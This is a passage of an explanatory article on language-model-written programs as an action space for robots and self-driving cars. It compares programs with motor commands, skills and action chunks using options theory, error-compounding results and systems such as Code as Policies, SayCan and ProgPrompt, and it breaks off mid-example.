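# Language model programs as an action space for long-horizon control in robotics and driving

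## What is a language model program, and what does it replace?

A robot arm or a self-driving car turns an instruction into motion through several layers of software. The top layer receives a request such as "clear the table" or "overtake the car ahead", and the bottom layer controls the currents in electric motors and the pressure on brake pads. Since the early 2020s, researchers have placed large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the upper layers. They can have the model issue movement commands one at a time, or have it write a short program that issues the commands as the machine runs it for seconds or minutes.

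*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) defines a language model program as "any program generated by a language model and executed on a system". This definition is broad enough to include a script that sorts a list. A program for a robot works by calling primitives, which are functions that engineers have usually built beforehand. Perception primitives return information about the scene, such as where the cup is or how fast the car behind is going, and control primitives move the machine. In the code-as-policy approach, such a program determines what the robot does, instead of a trained motor network.

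### The layers and their speeds

Roughly five layers lie between an instruction and a motion: task, manoeuvre, trajectory, tracking controller and actuator. For a car, the task is the trip and a manoeuvre is something like a lane change. The trajectory is the exact path and speed for the next few seconds. The tracking controller corrects the car's deviations from that trajectory, and the actuators are the steering motor, the engine and the brakes. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) gives the classic version of this hierarchy, with route, behaviour and motion planning above a control layer that outputs throttle, brake and steering. A robot arm has the same layers. "Clear the table" is a task, "pick up the cup" is a manoeuvre, the path of the gripper is a trajectory, and a controller in each joint keeps the arm on that path.

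Lower layers run faster. A survey by Zhang and Deng (2026) in *Neuro Inspired Robotics* reports that, on an arm, the software that chooses positions typically sends 5 to 50 of them a second. A joint controller running at up to 1,000 hertz (cycles per second) converts the difference between the wanted and actual positions into a torque, and a still faster loop regulates the motor current. Franka Robotics' arm accepts commands and returns measurements at 1,000 hertz, according to the company's *Franka Control Interface Overview*. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a similar arrangement in a humanoid, with a slow layer that reasons about goals, a middle layer that sets joint targets at 200 hertz, and a bottom layer that drives the actuators at 1,000 hertz.

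Control loops in cars run a little slower. The one in openpilot, an open-source driving assistant for ordinary cars, runs at 100 hertz. Driving software chooses manoeuvres far less often and plans them further ahead. *Self-Driving Cars* (2019) describes an architecture in which the component that selects a behaviour aims for a point about five seconds ahead.

A large language model is slow by any of these standards. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four general-purpose models drove a Toyota Corolla around a cone course in a parking lot. The median time between a model's previous action and its next driving command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. With GPT-6 Astra driving at walking or jogging pace, the car typically rolled about four metres between the camera frame on which a command was based and the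 moment the command took effect. In 4.9 seconds, a car at a motorway speed of 30 metres per second travels nearly 150 metres, and openpilot's control loop runs 490 times.

Smaller networks built for robots reply much faster, but still more slowly than a joint controller. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) reports 117 to 396 milliseconds per reply on a powerful desktop graphics card, and 304 to 2,603 milliseconds on a compact computer that fits inside a robot. Simulators often hide this delay because a simulated world can pause while the model computes.

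So a large model cannot sit at the bottom of the stack, but this doesn't determine how high it should sit or what it should pass to the layer below.

### Policies, action spaces, horizons and loops

A policy is a rule that picks an action from what the machine currently observes. Roh, Paxton and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Driving from Natural Language Instructions*, wrote the policy of a car that follows spoken directions as

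π : S × L → A

where S is the set of possible observations (here, images from a dashboard camera), L is the set of instructions, and A is the action space, the set of outputs the policy may choose from. In their case an action is a pair of numbers, one between 0 and 1 for the throttle and one between −1 and 1 for the steering.

The action space is a design choice, and the same car can have more than one. Roh and colleagues observed that driving involves "high-frequency controls but low-frequency decisions", so they added a high-level policy that chooses among five actions: left, right, straight, follow the lane, and finish. Each of the first four actions hands control to a lower-level policy, which steers until a signal marks the end of that sub-task.

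A task's horizon is the number of steps or decisions between its start and its completion, and it depends on the action space. A lane change that lasts six seconds takes 600 steps for a policy that sets the steering angle at 100 hertz. For a policy that can choose "change lane", it takes one. (Engineers also use the word for a span of time, as when a planner has a five-second horizon.)

Control is closed loop if new observations change what the machine does next, and open loop otherwise. One layer can be closed while the layer above it is open. Many trained robot policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, in a single pass. Zhang and Deng put the usual length at half a second to two seconds. While the robot executes the chunk, its joint controllers keep correcting their positions a thousand times a second, but new camera images don't affect the plan. If somebody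 moves the cup it is reaching for, the arm still goes to where the cup was. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly notes that a robot executing a one-second chunk of 50 commands is not making 50 new decisions per second.

With programs, the opposite is possible: the model can operate open loop while the robot's behaviour is closed loop. In one example from Liang and colleagues, the instruction is to move right until an apple comes into view, and the model writes a loop that keeps setting a sideways velocity for as long as the object detector finds no apple. The model plays no further part after writing the loop, but the robot still responds to new observations because every pass through the code queries the detector again.

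### One lane to the left, four ways

*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible outputs of a model into eight types, including predicted goal images and marked regions on an object. Four forms are enough to compare programs with their main alternatives. The table shows the instruction "move one lane left" in each form, with made-up but plausible numbers.

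| Output | "Move one lane left" | Left to other software |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator commands | Steer slightly left, then slightly right, then straight, with a new value many times a second | Only the torque that turns the wheel |
| Waypoints or an action chunk | Points in metres ahead and to the left: (20, 0.5), (40, 1.75), (60, 3.0), (80, 3.5) | Steering through the points |
| A named skill | `change_lane_left` | The path, the steering and usually the check for a gap |
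| A program | The code below | Whatever the called functions contain |

The program is a lightly adapted version of an example by Ma, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *LaMPilot*, a system in which language models write driving code for a simulator:

```python
left_lane = get_left_lane(ego)
while not is_safe_enter(left_lane):
    yield autopilot()
set_target_lane(left_lane)
```

Here `ego` is the car under control. The second line tests a predicate, a yes-or-no condition about the world, to check whether the left lane is safe to enter. If it isn't, the car drives normally for one step and the test runs again. Once it is, the last line makes the left lane the target and a control primitive steers the car. The lane change may take two seconds or forty, depending on traffic, and the model does not have to predict how long.

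The difference between a program and a named skill is smaller than the table suggests. For a plain lane change to the right, Ma and colleagues give a one-line program that sets the right-hand lane as the target, which amounts to choosing a skill in Python syntax. But a program can also include conditions, loops and arithmetic. Liang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the request to move a Coke can "a bit to the right". A plan in plain language would be to pick up the can, move it a bit right and put it down, which works only if the robot already has a skill for moving things a bit right. Their program grasps the can, reads the gripper's position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate and moves the gripper there. It doesn't need a prebuilt skill for moving things "a bit", but it does need prebuilt functions that find the can and move the gripper.

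Programs can also work at different layers of control. Liang and colleagues also had models write fast reactive controllers, including one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Ma and colleagues deliberately kept to a higher layer. Language models produce text piece by piece, they argued, so a long answer arrives too late for urgent work such as avoiding an obstacle, which the control functions should handle. This is a good reason to keep a language model from steering directly, but a weaker reason to prefer programs, since a named skill or a list of waypoints would also leave the urgent work to the control functions. Programs do have one speed advantage, because they can keep making decisions after the model has stopped. *Program Distillation* (2026) lists several systems that rely on this, turning a model's abilities into code that runs with no further calls to the model.

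A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network trained on demonstrations to turn images and an instruction directly into motions. Zhong and colleagues use the term more broadly, so that even *Code as Policies* counts as a VLA, but the narrow sense is more useful for comparing VLAs with language model programs. A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the result and revises the code over several turns.

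### The claim for programs

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, May 2023) makes a well-known argument that programs suit long tasks better than motor commands. The paper presents an agent that plays Minecraft by having OpenAI's GPT-4 write code. The researchers explain why the model writes code and doesn't issue motor commands: "programs can naturally represent temporally extended and compositional actions". Many long-horizon tasks in Minecraft, they add, need such actions.

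In December of that year, the first version of *LaMPilot* gave the same reason, in almost the same words, for using programs in driving. It replaced acceleration and steering commands with programs because of the "inherent capability of programs" to represent extended and compositional actions, and gave overtaking as an example of a task that requires such actions.

Both papers present this as a reason for their design, not as a finding. Wang and colleagues state it in their introduction, citing two earlier papers. They declined to compare their agent with ones that turn screen pixels into low-level controls, writing that the comparison would be unfair because their agent acts through a ready-made library of high-level game commands. They tested removing or replacing six parts of the system one at a time, such as the store of learned skills, but none of these tests replaced code with motor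 commands. Minecraft also has no motors, friction or sensor noise, so even a clear result there would have applied to a car only by analogy. When Ma and colleagues later revised their paper, the new introduction kept programs as the action space but dropped this reason for using them.

The claim combines properties that don't always occur together. The first is that a single choice governs the machine over many control steps. This is true of programs, but also of named skills and, for a second or two, action chunks. Even the plain driving command in *DrivingBench*, a steering percentage with a speed and a duration, can run for up to a minute. Duration therefore separates programs only from commands that expire almost at once, which is the comparison intended in both papers. The lane-change code also has an ending condition that depends on traffic rather than elapsed time. A well-built skill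 can have one too, if its builder thought of the right condition in advance.

Composition means building new behaviour out of existing pieces. Overtaking is a lane change to the left, faster driving until the other car is safely behind, and a lane change back. Someone with functions for changing lanes and measuring distances can write this without a new `overtake` function. Programs can also contain other programs, and Wang and colleagues used this heavily. Their agent saved each program that worked and could call it from later, more complicated ones. A plain ordered list of named skills is also a composition, but a more limited one, because it cannot repeat a step until something happens, choose between two continuations, or pass a measured position from one step to the next.

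Readability often accompanies the other two properties. *Voyager* does not mention it in the sentence that justifies the choice of code, but the abstract calls the agent's skills "temporally extended, interpretable, and compositional". Liang and colleagues also counted it as a benefit that people can read and edit the code. Readable code helps whoever has to check or repair the machine, but it does not improve the driving, and a network that nobody can read might still change lanes more smoothly. Readability is also limited to the code that is shown. Anyone can see that the lane-change program waits for `is_safe_enter` to return true, but the distances and speeds that count as safe are inside that function, which a person wrote.

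## Why might a program represent a long manoeuvre better than step-by-step commands?

The argument for long-lasting actions is older than language models. In the 1990s, researchers in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, defined such actions and worked out when they help and what drawbacks they have. Their theory supports part of the case for programs and sets some limits on the rest.

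### Options

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process. Time moves in equal steps. At each step the machine observes a state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state, and the outcome depends only on the current state and action. This setup has no way to express a course of action that goes on for a while. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added one, which they called an option. It has three parts:

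- an initiation set, which contains the states where the machine may start the option
- an internal policy, which picks the low-level action at every step while the option runs
- a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state it reaches

In an option for opening a door, the initiation set contains the states in which a door is present. The policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the termination condition is met when the door is open. A single motor command also counts as an option that always ends after one step, so a machine can choose from both short and long actions.

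Options last for different lengths of time, and any comparison between them has to allow for that. Sutton and colleagues write the best value obtainable from state s, using only a given set of options, as

V(s) = max over options o of E[ r + γᵏ V(s′) ]

Here k is the number of steps the option lasts, s′ is the state in which it ends, and E is the average over everything that might happen while the option runs. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The same discount applies within the option, so r = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ. If every option lasts one step, the equation becomes the ordinary one for single actions.

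Suppose a car can make 20 decisions a second, γ is 0.99, and a manoeuvre takes 12 seconds. The equation then multiplies any reward after the manoeuvre by 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 0.09. This factor is the same whether the car chose one option or 240 separate commands, so using an option does not by itself reduce the discounting.

Multi-step actions can reduce the work of finding a good plan. Sutton and colleagues illustrated this with a small grid of four rooms and a planning algorithm that works backwards from the goal, improving its estimates of the cells' values on each pass. With moves of one cell, correct values spread by one cell per pass, and most cells still had their initial value of zero after two passes. With eight multi-step actions, called options, that each walk to a doorway, every cell had an accurate value after two passes. The goal was itself a doorway, which they acknowledged was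 particularly favourable.

### Why a program counts as an option

The lane-change program in the previous section fits the definition. It can start wherever there is a lane to the left. Its policy is to drive normally until the gap is safe, and it ends once it has set the left lane as the target.

In the simplest kind of option, each decision depends only on the current state. A program has memory, so its decisions can also depend on what happened earlier. For example, a car in the left lane, level with a lorry, should keep going if it is overtaking, but brake and drop back if it has given up on overtaking. The traffic looks the same in both cases, and the right action depends on which line of the program is running. Sutton and colleagues allow for this with semi-Markov options, whose decisions may depend on everything that has happened since the option began. They introduced these partly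 because an option can't time out unless it keeps track of how long it has run.

With that extension, the ordinary parts of a program correspond to parts of an option. Variables hold the relevant history, branches make the policy depend on what the machine observes, and the test at the top of a loop determines when a stage ends. A function that calls other functions is an option that selects other options. The one restriction is that an option may not depend on events before it started. A program that reads a variable saved by an earlier program breaks this rule, unless one treats the saved variables as part of the state.

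*Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of this field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), also treats code from a language model as a policy that maps a state to an action.

Options can also be combined, since running one until it ends and then running another is itself an option. Wang and colleagues measured how much such reuse helped in Minecraft. In a new world, their agent needed 18 rounds of prompting on average to make a golden sword when it could call its saved programs, and 30 when it couldn't. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, had failed at all four of their test tasks. When given the saved programs, it completed three of the four at least once in three attempts. This is decent evidence that stored programs are useful building blocks.

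The older theory only partly applies to programs written by a language model. It covers a machine that chooses from a fixed set of options and can learn or calculate the value of each. A language model writes a new option for each request, usually without any estimate of its value, so the proofs that planning and learning find the best available option don't apply.

### Partial programs

Researchers were already writing programs of this sort for learning agents in the late 1990s. Parr and Russell's *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* introduced hierarchical abstract machines, which are partly specified programs. Each machine is a flow chart with four kinds of state. An action state acts on the environment, a call state runs another machine as a subroutine, and a stop state returns control to the caller. A choice state leaves the next step open, and reinforcement learning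 finds the best option.

Parr and Russell tested the idea in a simulated maze of about 3,600 states. The program had the robot pick a direction and follow the corridor to the next junction. At each obstacle, the robot could either back away and go around it or follow the wall, and it had to learn which to do. With the program, the robot took 270,000 iterations to reach a level that required 9,000,000 with ordinary learning. Parr and Russell wrote that the speedup "reflects the provision of knowledge" by whoever wrote the program.

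In *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell added parameters, memory variables and interrupts to an older notation for writing programs as state machines. Their simulated robot delivered mail, patrolled a building, recharged its battery and had to clean its camera lens whenever it got dirty. In the older notation, the programmer has to repeat the lens rule after every state of every machine, but an interrupt lets the programmer write it once. The new version needed nine machines instead of 63.

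Andre and Russell pointed out that equivalent programs in the two notations speed up learning by exactly the same amount. They compared the difference between the notations to that between Java and Boolean circuits, the networks of logic gates inside a chip. This suggests a modest reading of Wang and colleagues' claim that programs "naturally" represent extended actions. A richer language makes a behaviour easier to write down, which matters a great deal when a language model is writing the program, but it doesn't by itself give the machine any new behaviour.

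A function's name also doesn't guarantee how a robot will use it. The mail robot's program had a routine for travelling to a chosen destination, but didn't specify the route. The robot learned to use this routine to stay in the mail room, because waiting there for new mail earned more reward than patrolling.

The notation later became ALisp, essentially the programming language Lisp with choice points added. Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a learning method for it that finds the best policy consistent with the partial program. Language models now write the structure that people wrote in ALisp, and they generally leave no choices open for learning. The result is what Russell (2012), in lecture slides, calls an "extended choice-free action". If its structure is poor, no later learning stage will find the best policy that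 structure allows.

### Overtaking in five stages

Take a car that overtakes a slower one on a road with two lanes in the same direction. Here is a program for it, in the style of the lane-change example and with a few made-up function names:

```python
slow_car = get_car_ahead(ego)
home_lane = get_current_lane(ego)
left_lane = get_left_lane(ego)

while not is_safe_enter(left_lane):      # 1. wait for a gap on the left
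    yield autopilot()
set_target_lane(left_lane)               # 2. move left
while not is_in_lane(ego, left_lane):
    yield autopilot()
while not is_clear_of(ego, slow_car):    # 3. pass
    yield autopilot()
while not is_safe_enter(home_lane):      # 4. wait for a gap on the right
    yield autopilot()
set_target_lane(home_lane)               # 5. move right
while not is_in_lane(ego, home_lane):
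    yield autopilot()
```

The `autopilot` function steers towards the target lane and drives at a set speed, slowing down for any car in front.

Suppose a manoeuvre takes twelve seconds and a model controls the car directly at 20 commands per second. The model has to produce 240 commands. If each command has an independent 0.1% chance of an error that makes the manoeuvre fail, the chance of completing all 240 without such an error is 0.999²⁴⁰, or 78.7%, so more than one attempt in five fails.

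The five-stage program matches direct control's success rate of about 79% if each stage succeeds 95.3% of the time, since 0.953⁵ is about 0.79. A stage can therefore be 47 times as likely to fail as a single command without making the program less reliable than direct control. If each stage is 99% reliable, the program succeeds 95.1% of the time. At 90% per stage, it succeeds only 59% of the time, and direct control would be the better choice.

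These figures are illustrative, and their assumptions favour the program. At 20 commands a second, a bad steering command lasts a twentieth of a second, and the next one can usually correct it. If only one command in 10,000 makes the manoeuvre fail, direct control succeeds 97.6% of the time, and each stage of the program has to be 99.5% reliable to match that. Errors in neighbouring commands are also probably correlated. A model that misestimates a gap will probably keep doing so for a second or two, so there are fewer than 240 separate chances to fail.

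When the program runs, `autopilot` still sends the 240 commands. The program is better only if `autopilot` steers more reliably than the model would have. That is likely if `autopilot` is a well-tested controller, but the improvement then comes from the controller.

Programs and direct commands also tend to fail in different ways. With independent errors, about 213 attempts in 1,000 fail in no particular pattern, but a bug in a program repeats. If `is_clear_of` measures the distance from the middle of the car instead of its rear bumper, the car may cut in too early every time it overtakes. A robot arm that misses a cup through random error may well get it on the second try, whereas rerunning a faulty program in the same situation usually produces the same fault. A single percentage per stage doesn't show this difference, because a stage may work in every ordinary case and fail in every case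 of one unusual kind. However, engineers can reproduce a repeatable fault and correct it once for all later runs, and they can try to prove things about an unchanging program before it runs.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The calculation above treats each error as either fatal or harmless, but many real errors are neither and still change what the machine sees next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studied this problem in networks that learn by copying demonstrations. Standard learning theory assumes that a network will meet the same kinds of situation in use as in training. This does not hold for a driving network, because its own steering affects the next camera image. If the car drifts towards the kerb, its camera shows a view that competent human drivers rarely recorded, and the network becomes more likely to make another mistake.

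Ross and Bagnell's bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the horizon. Roughly, a network that errs with probability ε on familiar views has T chances to make its first mistake in a task of T steps, and that mistake can spoil up to T further steps. The worst case is therefore about T²ε mistakes. For 240 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 57.6 mistakes, compared with 0.24 if mistakes never led to others. To guard against this, Roh and colleagues added two cameras to their simulated car during training, turned about 14 degrees left and right, to imitate the view from a car that has gone off course.

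Later results differ for discrete and continuous actions. When actions are chosen from a discrete list, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that changing the training objective can remove the extra penalty for long tasks. Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are harder. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some control problems the error grows exponentially with the horizon, and longer demonstrations don't help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that a different learning procedure can't avoid this, so it examines other remedies, including action chunks.

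This is a better reason to use programs than the number of commands. A model that picks lanes and functions makes discrete choices and leaves the continuous steering to a feedback controller, which repeatedly steers the car back to its path. However, the theorems are about networks trained on demonstrations, and a language model that writes driving code didn't learn to do so by copying a driver's steering. They therefore can't predict how often its programs will fail. They also give no reason to prefer a program to a list of named manoeuvres.

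Such a list can work well by itself. Roh and colleagues' full two-level policy followed 97% of instructions in a simulated town that was absent from the training data. A single network that mapped images and words directly to throttle and steering followed 20%, and none that involved more than one junction. But the researchers had divided the driving into sub-tasks by hand. An older two-level design that they rebuilt for comparison followed only 7%, so having two levels is evidently not enough if they are badly designed or trained.

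*Driver Dojo* (Rietsch, Huang and colleagues, 2022) found no advantage for higher-level actions among agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic. One agent chose lanes and speeds, and another controlled the steering and pedals directly, with five settings for each. The steering-and-pedals agent did slightly better, even though the lane-and-speed agent had a simpler simulated car to control. With only two training runs per agent, this small gap is weak evidence that either is better. A third agent, with continuous steering and pedals, did much worse than both. The first two agents also chose a new action every 0.2 seconds, so the experiment is better evidence about the type of action than about how long an action should last.

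### The cost of deciding

The other main argument is about computation time. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that a machine with unlimited computing power doesn't need options, because single actions can always express the best policy. Any advantage of options must therefore come from limits on computation. The paper models these limits as a deliberation cost η, a penalty applied each time the machine switches to a new option but not when it continues with the current one.

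If an option has probability κ of continuing after each step, its expected discounted length is d = 1/(1 − γκ). The average penalty per step is η/d, or (1 − γκ)η. An action that always ends after one step has κ = 0, so it incurs the full η at every step. An overtaking stage lasts 48 steps on average, so its penalty per step is η/48, ignoring the discount.

With a large language model, the drawback of making many decisions is largely the waiting time. GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.9 seconds per command in *DrivingBench*. At that rate, 240 separate decisions would take almost 20 minutes, and even five decisions, one per stage, would take about 25 seconds, twice as long as the manoeuvre. A program needs one call to the model before the manoeuvre starts. Writing a program takes longer than writing a single command, but the car can keep driving normally in the meantime. This gives programs an advantage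 over named skills that the model picks one at a time, though a list of five well-built skills in one message would do equally well.

*The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* analyses two problems with long options. Small errors in the machine's model of the world build up while an option runs, and outside conditions can change unnoticed if the machine observes them only between options. The overtaking program partly avoids the second problem because it keeps checking the traffic, but it runs only the checks that its author included. In the third stage, for example, the program itself checks only the distance to the slow car.

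The best duration for an option may also vary from moment to moment. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed η with a cost learned for each state-option pair. That seems to suit driving better, because time spent deliberating does little harm on an empty road but a great deal beside a lorry.

### Stopping early

Suppose a motorcycle comes up fast in the left lane just after the overtaking program starts its second stage. The program checked the gap in the first stage and doesn't check it again, so the car keeps moving left unless `autopilot` reacts.

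Sutton and colleagues proved that a machine can often do better by stopping an option early than by always completing it. The machine stops option o in state s whenever Q(s, o), the expected value of continuing, is less than V(s), the expected value of choosing again. By their interruption theorem, a machine that follows this rule never does worse on average than one that completes every option, and it does strictly better from any state where it has some chance of interrupting an option.

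In one example, a simulated robot crosses an open space using seven options, each heading straight for a landmark. If it must complete every option, the best route takes 600 steps. If it can switch to the next landmark before reaching the current one, it cuts the corners and takes 474. In another example, a sliding mass must travel from position 0 to position 2 using one controller that stops at 1 and another that stops at 2. If the first controller runs to completion, the mass slows almost to a halt halfway and the trip takes over 200 steps. If the first controller can be interrupted, the trip takes 121.

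The rule requires Q and V, and a program written by a language model normally comes with neither. Explicit conditions, like the interrupts in Andre and Russell's language, have to replace the comparison of values. In the overtaking program, the loop in stage two could check the left lane on every iteration and return to the home lane if the gap closes. If the model doesn't write this check into the code, the layer below has to handle the closing gap.

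The model could also check the situation at regular intervals. Klissarov and colleagues use k for the number of steps between checks. With k = 1 the machine reconsiders at every step, and with k equal to the length of the option it finishes the option before reconsidering. If a language model takes several seconds to answer, frequent checks would use up the time that the program was supposed to save. Harb and colleagues show that, with a deliberation cost, the machine should switch only if the alternative is better by more than η.

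It is sometimes better to finish a manoeuvre than to interrupt it. Roh and colleagues designed their car to finish crossing a junction even if the passenger gives a new instruction halfway through. This agrees with the theorem, since a car in the middle of a left turn has little to gain from suddenly starting a right turn.

### Where the difficulty goes

Options can't outperform the best step-by-step policy, because every option ultimately produces low-level actions that a sufficiently good policy could choose one at a time. A machine restricted to options may do worse. In the landmark example, the shortest possible route took 425 steps, fewer than the options needed even with interruption. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal in the grid of rooms to the middle of a room, the planner could never fully solve the task with doorway options alone. Adding the single-cell moves back solved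 the problem but gave the planner more choices to consider.

Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The robot doesn't have to learn the motions, but the skill may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. A driving program that can only select whole lanes has a similar problem when it should edge slightly over the line to give a cyclist more room. Engineers could give the program access to the steering angle, but its author would then have to solve some of the fast control problems that the higher-level functions were meant to handle.

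Despite this limit, a program could still be better in practice, because nobody has the best step-by-step policy for driving in traffic. But the limit does restrict the ways in which a program can be better. A program may be easier to find, write or check than a good policy for individual commands, and it may need less computation while the car is moving.

Some of that ease comes from moving the hard parts into the functions the program calls. The overtaking program looks simple because `is_safe_enter` has to estimate the speed of the cars behind and predict what they will do. Experiments are needed to show how much measured success depends on such functions, but the example shows that the number of stages is partly arbitrary. An engineer could put all five stages inside a function called `overtake`, which would reduce the program to one line without making overtaking any easier. By the earlier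 arithmetic, that line would need to be only 78.7% reliable to match the 240 commands.

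## How does a language model write a working robot policy?

Liang and colleagues built Code as Policies with Codex, an OpenAI model that completes computer code. They did not train it further, so the prompt had to include all the information it needed about a particular robot.

### From an instruction to a running program

The prompt is itself a piece of Python. It starts with import statements, which list the available functions. A few examples follow, each consisting of an instruction in a comment and the correct code underneath. One prompt for moving objects on a table has just two examples, including this one (`goal` replaces a longer variable name):

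```python
from utils import get_pos, put_first_on_second

objs = ['purple block', 'purple bowl']
# move the purple bowl toward the left.
goal = get_pos('purple bowl') + [-0.3, 0]
put_first_on_second('purple bowl', goal)
```

A new instruction goes at the end as another comment, and the model continues with code. In one case, the instruction was to move the red block to the right, 5 cm at a time, while it was to the left of the blue bowl. The model wrote this (again with `goal` for the longer name):

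```python
while get_pos('red block')[0] < get_pos('blue bowl')[0]:
    goal = get_pos('red block') + [0.05, 0]
    put_first_on_second('red block', goal)
```

The first line calls a perception primitive twice. On the real robots, an off-the-shelf detector finds the named object in the camera image, and a depth camera turns the object's pixels into a position. The `[0]` selects the left-right coordinate, so the test is true when the block is left of the bowl.

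The second line gets the block's position again and adds 5 cm to the left-right coordinate. The third passes the result to a control primitive, which picks up the block and puts it down at the new position. Python then goes back to the first line.

If the block starts at 0.10 metres and the bowl is at 0.27, the arm makes four moves and leaves the block at 0.30. If somebody pushes the bowl further away, the arm makes more moves. If the gripper misses the block, the block stays where it is and the program tries again on the next pass, with no limit on the number of attempts. The program is closed loop only between moves, because it doesn't check where the bowl is during a pick-and-place.

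Neither example in the prompt contained a loop, so the model took the loop from its general knowledge of Python. The distances are partly guesses. One example uses 30 cm for "toward the left", so the model had to pick a smaller number itself for "a bit to the right".

Some instructions need functions that don't exist yet. For example, to find blocks above a certain size, the model wrote a call to `get_objs_bigger_than_area_th`, which had no definition. The software searches each program for undefined functions and uses a separate prompt to have the model write them. If a new function calls another undefined function, the process repeats. In this example, the process produced a function that computes an object's area by multiplying the width and height of its bounding box.

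Before running a program, the software rejects any code that contains import statements, names starting with two underscores, or calls to Python's `exec` and `eval`. These checks protect the computer but don't cover where the arm will go, so a program that puts a cup down past the edge of the table would pass.

### How well the programs worked

Liang and colleagues first tested the code without a robot. Their RoboCodeGen benchmark has 37 problems, such as finding the closest point in a set or writing a simple controller, and checks each answer with human-written tests. The best Codex model solved 95% when it could call functions first and define them later, and 81% when it had to write everything at once, a difference of five problems.

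The same method solved 39.8% of HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, with one randomly sampled answer per problem, and 53.0% with the model's most probable answer. The first figure is higher than the 36.0% of earlier systems, but it comes from 2022 models and is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

Another test compared code with reasoning in words. The model had to answer 51 questions about a list of object positions, such as which block was closest to a bowl or where to put three evenly spaced points between two bowls. It got 35% right when answering directly, 58% when reasoning step by step in words, and 98% when writing code. When reasoning in words, the model often chose a sensible method but got the arithmetic wrong, whereas Python did the arithmetic reliably.

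The main robot test used a simulated arm with coloured blocks and bowls, with 50 trials for each of 14 types of instruction. Liang and colleagues compared programs written by a language model with CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations, and with a language model that planned in words.

| Instructions and objects | Type of task | CLIPort | Plan in words | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
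| Both familiar | Several moves | 79% | 86% | 97% |
| Both familiar | Precise geometry | 97% | Not applicable | 89% |
| Both new | Several moves | 0% | 64% | 80% |
| Both new | Precise geometry | 1% | Not applicable | 62% |

Programs did much better than CLIPort on new instructions, but the comparison favours them because a scripted detector gave them the location of every object. The simulator also helped CLIPort by stopping it when it succeeded, since CLIPort couldn't detect when a task was finished. Without this help, its score on familiar tasks with several moves fell from 79% to 18%. Programs don't need this help because they include a condition for stopping.

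Planning in words is a closer comparison because it also uses a language model without robot training. Programs did better overall but not on every task. When told to put blocks in bowls of a different colour, the planner succeeded in 92% of trials and the programs in 60%.

Liang and colleagues also ran the system on real robots. One arm drew shapes on a whiteboard, another rearranged objects on a table, and a mobile robot fetched and carried items in an office kitchen. The researchers published videos and lists of commands but no success rates, and attributed many failures to inaccurate object detection.

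The stated limits mostly concern the available functions and the examples in the prompt. A program can't respond to anything its perception functions don't detect, such as whether a path is "bumpy", or make a movement that its control functions don't provide. The model also did poorly on commands much longer or more complex than those in its prompt. "Build a house with the blocks" would be difficult because no example showed how to build a complex structure. The system assumed that every instruction was feasible and couldn't determine beforehand whether a program was correct.

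### Choosing from a fixed list of skills

A few months earlier, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, had presented SayCan, in which a language model chooses among skills instead of writing code. Each skill is a trained behaviour with a short description, such as "pick up the sponge". At every step, the software gives each skill a score:

score = p(description | instruction and steps so far) × p(success | current state)

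The first probability comes from the language model and measures how well the skill fits as the next step. The second comes from a value function, a network that estimates whether the skill would succeed from the robot's current situation. The robot runs the skill with the highest score, adds that skill's description to the list of steps and repeats the process until "done" scores highest.

Suppose someone asks a robot for help with a spill and no sponge is in view. "Pick up the sponge" might get 0.5 from the language model but only 0.1 from the value function, and multiplying them gives a score of 0.05. "Find a sponge" might get 0.3 and 0.9, for a score of 0.27, so the robot looks for the sponge first.

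Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of instructions and carried out 74% successfully. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value function, which estimates what is possible, SayCan planned correctly for 67% of instructions in the mock kitchen. Code as Policies has no such estimate unless a programmer supplies one as a function.

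Ahn and colleagues identified the range and quality of the skills on SayCan's fixed list as the system's primary bottleneck. They proposed 551 skills for 17 objects but used only the ones that worked well and combined easily. After they added skills for using a drawer, the robot planned all 21 test requests correctly but completed only a third of them.

### Plans with assertions

Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022), in *ProgPrompt*, took an approach between these two. Their prompt also looks like Python, with imported actions, a list of the objects present and a few example programs. The model then writes a whole plan, but the plan is mostly a list of named actions with checks between them. Here is the start of one for putting salmon in a microwave:

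```
# 1: grab salmon
assert('close' to 'salmon')
else: find('salmon')
grab('salmon')
```

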